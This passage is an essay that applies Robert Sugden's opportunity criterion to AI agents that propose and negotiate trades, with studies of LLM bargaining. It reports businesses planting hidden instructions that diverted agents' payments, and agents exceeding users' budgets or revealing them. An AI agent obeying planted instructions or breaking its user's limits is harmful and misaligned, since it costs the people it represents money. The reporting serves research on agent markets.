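This can happen even if the refuse button is as easy to find as before, so it's a different problem from an interface that obstructs refusal. Even a temporary influence can matter. If Ana permanently signs away four hours on Monday, she has lost them even if she returns to her old view by Friday. Robert Sugden thinks people's freedom to accept or refuse matters even when their preferences are unstable, but a second chance to refuse is worth less if the same system can try to persuade her again.

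Standards that don't depend on anyone's approval are harder to satisfy by changing what people want. If the cooperative guarantees everyone 10 hours and Ben has 8, the system can't meet the guarantee by persuading him that 8 is enough. It could still persuade the members to vote for a lower guarantee, so they would need advice from someone else before voting.

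## Sugden's test: repeated chances to accept or refuse

When an AI system can change what the members want, their preferences are a poor guide to whether it serves them well. Economists had a similar problem before anyone used AI to propose trades. Behavioural economists, who use psychology to explain people's decisions, keep finding that choices depend on details that seem irrelevant to anyone's welfare, such as how the options are described. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), the behavioural economist Robert Sugden proposed judging markets by what people are free to choose, which doesn't require people to have consistent preferences.

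Sugden wanted to keep the old idea of consumer sovereignty, which economists often explain as the satisfaction of preferences. But a sovereign, he points out in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, says what she wants and her subjects obey. She doesn't report her preferences to an observer, such as the designer of a social welfare function, who then decides how much weight to give them.

### Why Sugden doesn't correct people's preferences

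Other behavioural economists treat many inconsistent choices as mistakes. They judge a person's welfare by what she would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that this assumes a rational agent inside each of us, with consistent preferences that our psychology distorts. Nobody has explained how that agent would reason its way to those preferences.

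One of Sugden's examples is an experiment by Douglas Bernheim and two colleagues, who asked people to value the same investment twice, described once by its final payout and once by its rate of return. When someone gave two different values and also misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that both descriptions are accurate, like the same sentence in two languages. Someone who can't translate between them is inconsistent, but that doesn't show which of her answers is right. He accepts that some mistakes are clear, such as choosing a box because you misremember what is in it.

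Sugden had already reached a similar view of liberty through the debate over Amartya Sen's theorem about Prude and Lewd. He describes a man who wants to continue a long friendship with a woman without marrying her, but would rather marry her than lose her to another admirer. The admirer proposes, so the friend proposes too, and she accepts the friend. Under Sen's definition of liberty, if two outcomes differ only in a person's private matter, such as whether he marries, society must rank them as that person does. By that definition the marriage violates the friend's liberty even though he proposed, because he would have preferred that nobody marry. Sugden concluded that liberty is a property of the procedure by which people's choices lead to outcomes, and that no ranking of the outcomes can capture it.

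### Opportunities for one person and for a group

A person's opportunity set contains all the options open to them. If Ana has 20 hours and can sell any of them for $10 each, her set runs from 20 hours and no money to no hours and $200. The individual version of Sugden's criterion is that any expansion of this set is in her interest, whatever she turns out to prefer. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can't know whether at 75 you will want to take a cruise or leave your money to a home for stray dogs, but you can tell that a bigger pension is better.

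Sugden developed this view most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He addresses citizens who are deciding which rules would suit them, rather than an official who wants to maximize welfare. His ideal citizen, whom he calls a responsible agent, regards her past, present and future choices as her own even when they conflict. She doesn't need to predict what she will want later, because she will make the later choices herself.

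But one person's opportunities depend on what other people choose. If Chloe starts buying evening hours, the price may rise from $10 to $12, so $60 will buy Ben five hours instead of six. Sugden accepts this and says "markets cannot be fair" in the sense of protecting everyone's opportunities from other people's choices. To assess a whole economy, he therefore uses an interactive version of the criterion, which concerns what groups of people can do by trading with each other.

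A trade is feasible for a group of members, from one person up to all three, if they can carry it out with what they own between them. The Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion requires every feasible trade to be open to the group unless at least one of its members has a plainly better option, meaning the same goods with more money. People's choices must also fit together, so that every hour someone buys is an hour someone sells. Crettez (2022) notes in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* that a weaker version covers only the group of all members.

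The strong version includes a right to refuse because a group can consist of one person. Someone on her own has no one to trade with, so each member must be able to keep exactly what she has or do better.

### Why a competitive market passes

Sugden proved that every competitive equilibrium satisfies the strong version. The theorem assumes that everyone can trade as much of what they own as they like at the same prices, that the amounts people want to buy and sell at those prices are equal, and that everyone prefers more money to less. It doesn't assume that anyone's choices are consistent.

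The proof is by contradiction. Suppose evening hours sell for $10, and Ana and Ben complain that the market stopped them from making a different trade, in which Ben gives Ana three hours for $36. At the market price, three hours are worth $30, so Ana would lose $6 and Ben would gain $6. Their gains and losses must add up to zero, because whatever one of them gives, the other receives.

If both figures were zero, the trade would be at the market price and they could have made it already. Otherwise, someone's figure is negative, and that person could have ended up with the same goods and more money by trading on the market. Here that person is Ana, who could have bought three hours for $30 and had no reason to pay $36, so the complaint fails. The same argument works for a group of any size trading any number of goods.

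It doesn't work if people face different prices. Suppose the system pays members $8 for an hour and charges them $14. Chloe could sell an hour directly to Ben for $11, and each would be $3 better off than if they dealt with the system. If the system prevents this trade, it fails the test, even if Chloe and Ben never think of it.

### Tea in the morning, coffee at night

Suppose Ben has a voucher for a tin of coffee, which he can collect on Saturday. Every morning he would rather it were for tea, and every evening he wants coffee again. A dealer will change the voucher for $1. Ben pays to change it to tea on Monday morning, pays to change it back on Monday evening, and does the same on Tuesday. After four swaps he has the voucher he started with and $4 less. (If he were buying a cup to drink each time, there would be nothing odd about this, because he would be getting the drink he wanted when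 he wanted it.)

These swaps are hard to judge by preference satisfaction. Each of the four gave Ben something he preferred at the time, even after paying the dollar. Yet he ended up with the same voucher and less money, which is worse by both his morning and his evening preferences. To settle this, we would have to decide which drink he really wants. He should have made no swaps if it's coffee and one if it's tea.

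On Sugden's view, we don't have to decide. Ben was free each time to keep the voucher or change it, and if he regards all four choices as his own, he can't complain that he was free to make them. He might still complain about paying $1 a swap. If a swap costs the dealer 10 cents, a rival could charge 50 cents and still make a profit, and others could charge less. Once competition has brought the price down to 10 cents, the four swaps cost Ben 40 cents instead of $4. If another customer wants tea whenever Ben wants coffee, they could also swap with each other for nothing, and a scheme that stopped them would fail the interactive version.

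*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) showed that the result also holds in markets that last several periods, where people may keep changing their minds. Sugden explains its simplest case in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*. Everyone starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, to use up over two periods. In the first period, people care three times as much about money as about wine, and they plan as if this will continue. In the second, they care three times as much about wine as about money.

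| | Price of wine, first then second period | Money and wine used in first period | Money and wine used in second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traders | 1/3, then 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Competing traders | 1, then 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Without traders, wine is cheap in the first period and nine times as expensive in the second, because everyone then wants more of it and nobody has any to spare. Traders who foresee this buy wine in the first period to sell in the second, and they compete until the price is the same in both and their profit is zero. Each person sells half a unit of wine and later buys it back for the same amount. In effect, people trade with their later selves and lose no money by changing their minds.

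However, the traders have made people worse off by the preferences they had at first. Those preferences covered both periods, and Sugden's formula for them gives the whole result a score of −0.84 with the traders and −0.69 without (higher is better). The traders would therefore fail ParetoUD, the standard from Carroll and colleagues that protects every set of preferences a person could come to have. Sugden accepts the traders because he gives each self authority only over its own choices. The person in the first period decides how much wine to keep, but has no say over what happens to it in the second period.

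This seems reasonable for wine. But competition limits only how much Ben loses on each swap, not how many swaps he makes. That limit may have been enough protection when every swap meant a trip to a shop. An AI agent that followed his moods from minute to minute could make 1,000 swaps in a week, which would cost him $100 even at 10 cents each.

### An accept-or-refuse test for AI

Sugden developed his criterion for markets. The following test, which he did not propose, extends it to AI-mediated exchange, in which an AI system proposes, negotiates or carries out trades for the people bound by them.

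| Requirement | In the workshop | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Members can keep what they have | Nobody's hours change until they accept a swap | Each member's hours before and after every offer, including offers they refused |
| The system doesn't block trades | Members can propose swaps to each other as well as answer the system's | Every proposal, including those the system didn't pass on |
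| Everyone gets the same terms | Anyone can buy or sell a given hour at one posted price | The price each member saw, and when |
| Members choose again each time | The system asks about each week's hours, and doesn't rely on a general consent from the day they joined | The date of every question and answer |
| Members can withdraw | They can cancel a standing instruction at any time, and can buy back hours at the current price | Every request to withdraw, with how long it took and what it cost |

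The right to withdraw doesn't include a right to undo a completed trade. If Ana has sold Ben an evening and he has promised a customer a bicycle that night, she can get the evening back only by offering him enough to give it up. Otherwise nobody could rely on time they had bought. A cooling-off period would be compatible with the test if both sides knew about it when they agreed the price.

Members could also let the system accept some swaps for them. Ana might tell it to take any morning hour in exchange for an evening one. This seems consistent with Sugden's view as long as she gave the instruction herself and can cancel it before the next swap. A system that swapped her hours based only on a prediction that she would accept would still fail the test.

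The theorem makes the record easier to check. Three members can form only four groups of two or more, so an auditor could check each one for a missed trade, but a hundred members can form about 10³⁰ groups. If everyone could trade at the same prices and the market cleared, no group missed a trade, so the auditor only has to check the prices and totals. This shortcut works best when many people are trading similar things. With three members and 60 different hours, there may be no going price for Tuesday at 7 a.m., so the auditor would have to look at the proposals one by one.

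Posted prices would also prevent the system from charging Ben extra if it worked out that he was desperate for a Friday evening. Sugden does accept different prices in one kind of case, taken from the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit. Most of the cost of a bridge comes before anyone crosses it. Dupuit recommended charging higher tolls to people who would pay more, provided that the tolls only just covered the total cost. AI developers also spend heavily before they have any customers, so they could defend different fees for access in the same way. It would be harder to defend charging Ben more than Ana for the same hour in a workshop that already exists.

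Even a complete record of people's choices can't show whether the system shaped what they wanted. The test therefore needs a separate check on how the system persuades people, and evidence that they could really refuse.

### When people would rather have fewer options

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe two food stands at Chicago's O'Hare airport, one selling fruit and yoghurt and the other selling cinnamon buns. A traveller heads for the fruit, smells the buns and buys one instead. Thaler and Sunstein explain this by dividing her into a far-sighted Planner and an impulsive Doer. They want policymakers to "nudge" people towards what the Planner wants, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. If they are right, an extra option can make someone worse off by her own standards.

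Sugden replies with a story about himself. On Friday he plans to spend Saturday cleaning the patio. When he wakes up to sunshine, he goes to the beach instead and orders crab sandwiches at a café. The owner had seen the forecast and bought extra crab because she expected people to come on impulse. She ignored his plan and prepared for what he would want when the time came. He is glad she did, and he sees no reason to treat the man who planned to clean the patio as his real self.

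The example is a good argument against the view that plans always deserve more respect than impulses. It's less convincing about gambling or alcohol, where many people say their own impulses are the problem. Sugden later conceded that his book had perhaps been too casual in doubting that such cases are common. He also approves of some protections, such as a regulator making the important clauses in insurance policies stand out. People can reasonably want this, because most would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew. He is more doubtful about fuel-economy rules based on the claim that car buyers ignore running costs, because buyers may not agree that they do.

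This suggests a workable rule for AI. The system may hide or delay certain offers if a member has recognized a weakness and asked for help with it, but shouldn't do so based on its own diagnosis. For example, it may hide offers from Ben after 10 p.m. if he asks it to, but not because it has decided he can't be trusted at that hour.

Too many options can also be a burden even without temptation. In one experiment, shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could taste six. Sugden points out that later research did not replicate the result, and that Amazon and Walmart have done very well by offering enormous ranges. Mitrouchev, in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, replies that jam is easy to compare because people know what they like and shops sort it by type. Mortgages and phone contracts take much more effort to compare. Comparison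 websites help, but choosing between those websites also takes effort.

An AI system could easily produce this kind of overload. If Ana and Ben have 20 hours each, they could exchange one hour for another in 20 × 20 = 400 ways, and few people would want to read all those offers. The system could show a short list without failing the test, as long as members can see the rest and change how it chooses the list. But most people will look only at the list, so whoever writes the rule for choosing it still has a lot of influence.

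The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo raise a problem that Ben could not solve with any filter. They imagine a hypermarket opening near a small German town and changing what the residents want. Sugden admits that his book didn't consider one version of this, where the hypermarket changes its customers' tastes and those tastes then spread to people who never shopped there. Something similar could happen if Ana and Ben took up the system's trading habits and Chloe came to feel she had to join in.

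### Binding a future self

Some people want to remove some of their own future options. In an example from Sugden's book that Mitrouchev discusses, Jane can choose between fruit and cake today and again tomorrow, but she would like only fruit to be available tomorrow. By the individual version of the criterion, she is better off with cake available too, because that gives her a larger set of options. Yet if we respect people's choices because they are theirs, we should respect her choice of the smaller set.

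The economist Christian Schubert raised this objection to Sugden. Sugden's ideal responsible agent has no wish to restrict her own future choices, and in his formal work he gives no value to an opportunity to do so. He also points out that people can't rely on a market to provide such restrictions. If they will pay for a lock on the fridge, someone will sell them one, but someone else will sell them a key when they want to get in. A restriction may therefore work only if the law forbids some trades that both sides want.

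Schubert would instead judge institutions by whether people can try out and learn new preferences. Sugden answers by asking where you would rather do your weekly shopping, at a supermarket that stocks everything you normally buy or at a small shop that sells only exotic things you have never tried. Most people care more about getting what they want than about learning new preferences. But this answer doesn't help Jane, who already knows what she wants for tomorrow. Sugden accepts that the criterion may need some amendment for cases like hers, which he considers exceptional.

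AI makes the issue more practical because it can hold people to their plans more reliably. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, might not trust a friend to keep refusing. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, as long as the person can't switch it off. But under the accept-or-refuse test, Alice has the right to withdraw an instruction at any time, which would make the commitment worthless.

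In the workshop, a commitment would also restrict other people. If Ana asks the system to stop her from selling her mornings, it must refuse Ben's offer to buy one, even if she has since become happy to sell. The cooperative could allow such commitments for a fixed period, say four weeks, and make each renewal a fresh choice. Ana would then be held to her decision for that period, and Ben would know when to ask again. This departs slightly from Sugden's criterion as he states it, but the members could agree to it in advance.

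### Choices that leave no second chance

Repeated chances to refuse are less useful when the first acceptance can't be undone. In Sugden's wine market, someone who sells wine too early can buy it back, because traders have stored it, but someone who drinks it can't get it back. Similarly, Ana can stop sharing her calendar with the system, but she can't take back what it has already told her customers.

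Economists sometimes treat a person's earlier and later selves as two people, so that the first can harm the second. Sugden accepts that the earlier self's choices affect the later self's options, but he doesn't think this gives the later self grounds for complaint. A person who identifies with all her choices accepts that she had the authority to make the earlier ones. On this view, if Ana permanently sells all her hours on Monday and regrets it on Friday, she has no complaint, because she had the opportunity to keep them and chose to sell.

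The reply is consistent, but it makes a lot depend on a single choice. Sugden values opportunity because we can't predict what we will want. That seems like a reason to be especially careful about trades that leave us with very little to choose from later. His criterion allows this care but doesn't require it, because a scheme can pass even if one person uses up all her options in the first week.

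One remedy is to ask Ana twice before an irreversible trade, but this helps much only if the system doesn't try to persuade her again before the second question. In the earlier case, half of the possible swaps suit her, and a persuasive system gets her to accept 90% of those and 80% of the others. Suppose that without persuasion she would still accept 90% of the suitable swaps but only 20% of the unsuitable ones, and that her two answers are independent. If the system persuades her both times, about 56% of the swaps she accepts twice will suit her, compared with 53% if it asks once. If it persuades her only the first time, the figure is about 84%. That is optimistic, because people like to stick to what they have said, so her answers probably wouldn't be fully independent. Where possible, it would be safer for the system to offer a three-month lease of the hours before it offers a permanent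 sale.

### Unequal starting points

Suppose Ana starts with 40 hours, Ben with 18 and Chloe with 2. At $10 an hour, their hours are worth $400, $180 and $20. If they can all trade at that price and the market clears, the scheme satisfies the strong version of the criterion, just as it would if they had started with 20 hours each. The criterion takes endowments as given, however unequal they are.

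In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, Sugden (2010) suggests treating fairness between people as a question about real income, meaning what their money can buy. He thinks we can measure this meaningfully once people have the opportunity to trade for mutual advantage. So a society could use his criterion for its trading rules and a separate principle for its taxes. According to Mitrouchev, Sugden also argues in his 2018 book that the idea of a fair starting point is in tension with how real markets work. Sugden thinks people stay committed to the market because each of them can go on expecting to benefit from it.

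That expectation can fail when the rules change. Suppose the cooperative merges its market with a second workshop's, and the price of an evening hour rises from $8 to $12. The merger creates new possible trades, so Sugden would say that interactive opportunity has increased. But Ben, who was buying five hours a week for $40, now pays $60 for them.

Crettez proposes accepting a reform of this kind only if everyone can still make the choice they made before it. He shows that a set of transfers can achieve this. Buyers receive the price increase multiplied by the amount they used to buy, and sellers pay the increase multiplied by the amount they used to sell. Ben receives 5 × $4 = $20, which covers the added cost of his five hours. If Ana sold him those hours, she pays $20 of the $60 she now earns from them and keeps $40, as before. The transfers add up to zero because every hour someone bought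 was an hour someone else sold.

This protects Ben from losing out through the merger, but it also preserves any earlier inequality. If Chloe had only two hours before the merger, she has the equivalent of two hours now. The cooperative's floor of 10 hours each would help her more, and it would be compatible with Sugden's criterion if the members made it part of everyone's endowment before trading began. But the scheme would fail the criterion if they also forbade her to sell those hours, because that would block trades that she and a buyer both wanted.

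An endowment also has to contain something that other people want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models exchange between people and an AI that pursues its own goals. When the AI doesn't care about people, exchange can leave them better off than their baseline only while the AI depends on them enough. If the AI can do without them, it has little reason to improve its offers, however often people refuse them.

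## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

Each member of the workshop could have an AI agent, with a rough model of their preferences, bargain with the other members' agents so that nobody has to read through hundreds of possible swaps. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier (2025) proposes something like this for whole societies. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

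### Bargains instead of rules

Krier starts from externalities, which governments usually deal with through general rules, such as a ban on cars or a limit on noise. They do so because the people involved can't easily find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. Krier thinks AI agents could reduce them so much that people would settle many conflicts over externalities by agreement. He suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

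In one of his examples, a delivery company's agent wants to send a diesel truck down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for letting it through, and the company's agent compares this with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to nothing. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution. A billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make a public offer to everyone he was shutting out.

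Under Krier's proposal, the state would still decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls this a constitutional choice, and would start with the rights that courts have already established and let democratic politics revise them. The state would also enforce contracts and criminal law, and would prohibit things that nobody can sensibly put a price on, such as creating a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. He would settle some community questions by a vote in which everyone counts equally. Public money could pay for a basic agent for anyone who can't afford one, much as it pays for public defenders.

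### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would settle such conflicts efficiently no matter who held the right at the start. Suppose having a party is worth $60 to Ben, and a quiet evening is worth $100 to his neighbor Chloe.

| Who holds the right | Chloe's money | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe | Any amount | Ben offers at most $60 and Chloe wants $100, so there is no deal and the evening is quiet |
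| Ben | $100 or more | Chloe pays Ben between $60 and $100, and the evening is quiet |
| Ben | $20 | Ben turns down $20, and the party goes ahead |

In the first two cases, the evening is quiet because quiet is worth more than the party. Who holds the right still matters to both of them, because if they settle on $80, Chloe ends up $80 poorer than if she had held the right.

In the third case, the party goes ahead even though Chloe dislikes noise just as much as before. This could happen even if the agents negotiated perfectly and finished in a second, because what people agree to depends on what they own when the bargaining begins. Chloe might be able to borrow the other $40, but she couldn't do that every Friday.

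Krier recognizes this problem. He says a poor farmer who needs cash now might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little. He also notes that people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which gives whoever starts with the right another advantage. He suggests giving everyone a free basic agent, but that wouldn't help Chloe, because even the best agent would have only $20 to offer. His other suggestion, giving everyone some "agent wealth" to spend as they like, could help her if it were large enough and Ben would accept it as payment. That would redistribute wealth before trade, which Sugden's criterion also leaves to a separate principle.

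### Private information

Ben might also lie about how much he values the party. If he holds the right, he has a reason to say the party is worth $95 to him, and easier communication won't make him more honest. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this incentive to lie limits what any set of bargaining rules can achieve.

For example, suppose the party is worth either $10 or $90 to Ben, and quiet is worth either $20 or $100 to Chloe. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. The party should go ahead only when it's worth $90 to Ben and quiet is worth $20 to Chloe. In the other three cases, choosing quiet over the party gains $10, $90 or $10, so perfect bargaining would produce an average gain of $110/4 = $27.50 across the four cases.

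But the rules also have to make honesty worthwhile. When quiet is worth $100 to Chloe, she could pretend it's worth only $20. She would then get quiet half the time, for no more than $20 on average, and so gain at least ½ × $80 = $40. To keep her honest, the rules must let her gain at least that much whenever quiet is worth $100 to her. This happens half the time, so her honesty requires an average of at least $20. Ben could likewise pretend that a $10 party is worth $90, so his honesty requires another $20. The total is $40, but the bargain creates only $27.50 on average. Unless an outsider pays the difference, any set of rules they are both willing to use will sometimes get the wrong result.

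The general theorem covers two people whose values are private and could fall anywhere within overlapping ranges. Agents could get around it if they knew their users' true values, couldn't lie and could prove this to each other. But Ben would do better with an agent that bluffs. Krier expects competition between companies to make agents loyal advocates for their users, and some companies would presumably sell agents that bluff.

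A central rule would not necessarily do better, because the regulator doesn't know the true figures either. If the city banned parties, the average gain would be (10 + 90 + 10 − 70)/4 = $10. If the agents could only trade quiet at a fixed price of $50, they would make a deal only when the party was worth $10 and quiet was worth $100, for an average gain of 90/4 = $22.50. The fixed-price trade does better in this example, but the ban could do better with other numbers.

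### Hold-outs

Bargaining gets harder when a deal needs many people's consent. In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and every homeowner nearby has to agree. One of them could demand a ridiculous price, knowing the deal can't happen without her. Krier's solution is a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these into a single offer with the same payout for everyone. He says owners then do best by answering honestly, because asking for too much might prevent the deal but can't increase their own payment.

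That depends on how the club sets the payout. Suppose three owners have true minimums of $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000, and the developer would pay up to $90,000. The minimums add up to $60,000, so a deal could satisfy everyone. If the developer offers the full $90,000 and the club splits it equally, each owner gets $30,000. Nobody gains by lying, but the third owner refuses. If the club instead raises the common payout until everyone accepts, it needs 3 × $40,000 = $120,000, which is more than the developer would pay. Paying each owner what they ask for would make a deal possible, but it would also give each of them a reason to ask for more.

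Krier proposes two further remedies that make refusal expensive. The first is a tax on the price each owner claims. At 1% a year, someone who claimed $10 million to block the building would owe $100,000 annually. The second requires any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose out, such as tenants whose rents stay high. These measures would discourage bluffing, but they would also charge an owner who sincerely loves her street and has very little money. Her consent would then be weaker evidence that she wanted the deal, because refusing would cost her a lot.

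### Auctions with equal budgets

Chloe couldn't buy her quiet evening because she had only $20. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a market designed to avoid this, in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Users' agents spend it in auctions for shared resources, such as computing power, datasets and priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of resources by his envy test. A division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle, including any unspent currency, to their own.

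Suppose each member of the workshop gets 60 credits to spend on 20 morning hours and 40 other hours. Ben has lost his day job, so he and Ana both want mornings now, and each values one morning hour as much as five others. Chloe still doesn't mind which hours she gets. If a morning hour costs 6 credits and any other hour costs 1.5, Ana and Ben buy 10 morning hours each and Chloe buys the other 40 hours, so all the hours are sold. Chloe has four times as many hours as Ana, but Ana doesn't envy her, because to Ana those 40 hours are worth only 8 morning hours. Chloe doesn't envy Ana either, because swapping would leave her with 10 hours instead of 40.

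This works because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another member's bundle could have bought it. The procedure doesn't require any particular division of the hours or any comparison of Ana's welfare with Chloe's, but it does include one distributive condition, which is that budgets are equal. It also works well when preferences change. If the cooperative issues new credits every month, Ben can bid for evenings again when he finds another job, and nobody's past purchases make them permanently richer.

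Budgets stay equal only if people can't buy more credits. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers letting people exchange the special currency for ordinary money, under regulation. If Ana could buy another 60 credits with dollars, she could outbid Ben for mornings, and he would probably envy her. Equal budgets also don't account for differences in need, so a member who had to work twice as long to earn a living would get no extra credits.

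The paper isn't entirely consistent about skill. It says that equal budgets would reduce the unfair advantage of people with more capable agents, but later says that those agents may bid more effectively. The later claim seems more accurate. If Chloe's agent foolishly spent all her credits on 10 morning hours, she would envy anyone who had more hours, even though everyone began with 60 credits.

### A simulated market

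How much skill matters depends on how well real agents trade. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and a language model acted for each of them. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. If the purchase met every requirement, the customer gained its value minus the price. Otherwise, the customer lost the money.

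When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, but the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Sugden was thinking of people who choose for themselves when he held that more options are always in a person's interest. Customers may well lose from a longer list if their agents choose badly from it.

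The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely choosing the third. In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices. An agent that accepts the first passable offer also makes little use of its customer's right to refuse, although a record of the trade would show that it could have refused.

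Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards or with hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but the manipulation often worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, and hidden instructions frequently diverted all of those models' payments to the dishonest business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. The customers were also invented, so the experiment could not measure whether real people would be satisfied with the meals.

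### Stronger and weaker agents

Krier expects good agents to become as ordinary as phones, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. So far, though, agents differ quite a lot in quality. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget.

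Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models, including GPT-3.5, as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. Compared with a negotiation between two strong agents, a weak buyer paid 1% to 2% more and a weak seller received 7% to 14% less. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage, since the wholesale cost stays the same when the price drops.

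Some agents also broke their instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Other agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Even agents that stayed within their limits bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels.

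Ordinary software could block a purchase that goes over budget, but it would have much more trouble detecting that a better deal was available. More recent research suggests that buying the most capable model doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, achieved 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu count delay as a loss, and by that measure it wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gains. Only the buyer had private information, so this was an easier problem than Myerson and Satterthwaite's.

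More capable models created more value. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But capability didn't reliably predict who got the larger share. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to another company's model, the worst result of any top model.

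The shares depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. This makes sense because a patient bargainer can wait for a better offer. It also means that two people with the same model could get quite different deals if only one of them knows how to set it up.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it negotiated, although larger Gemini models did better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents represented the information accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers.

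*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that agents mostly didn't bargain differently when they had a better outside option and less time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more in a strong position than in a weak one. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the right to refuse. A good outside option usually helps people even when they accept an offer, because the other side knows they could walk away, but it helps much less if their own agent ignores it.

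### Whether people notice a worse bargain

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of them, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees later exchanged the items in person.

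Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose trades didn't count. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then its most advanced. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, differences of around 12% or 13% of the average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

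People mostly didn't notice the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time by chance.

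With only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. They were also colleagues trading cheap household items, and might have been more careful if their rent or wages had been at stake. But they saw their results from all four markets before they answered, so they had a better basis for comparison than ordinary customers would.

This is a problem for Krier's argument, because he expects users to identify bad agents quickly and switch to better ones. They may not if a bad bargain feels the same as a good one. Anthropic could measure the gap because it ran several versions of the same market with different models. In an ordinary market, the bike sells once, and its owner never finds out that it could have sold for $27 more. Users would probably need an independent organization to test agents in parallel markets and publish the results.

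People would also struggle to solve the problem by giving better instructions. Some participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no significant effect on how often they sold things or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, on how much they got. Liang and Xu's result about patience was different, perhaps because the instructions in that study gave agents exact figures for the cost of waiting instead of a general bargaining style.

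### A village with personal agents

The closest thing to a field trial of Krier's proposal took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Northern California. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* names his essay as one of its inspirations. Beforehand, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would start trading time slots, access to venues and political support, and that some might use strategies their owners wouldn't approve of.

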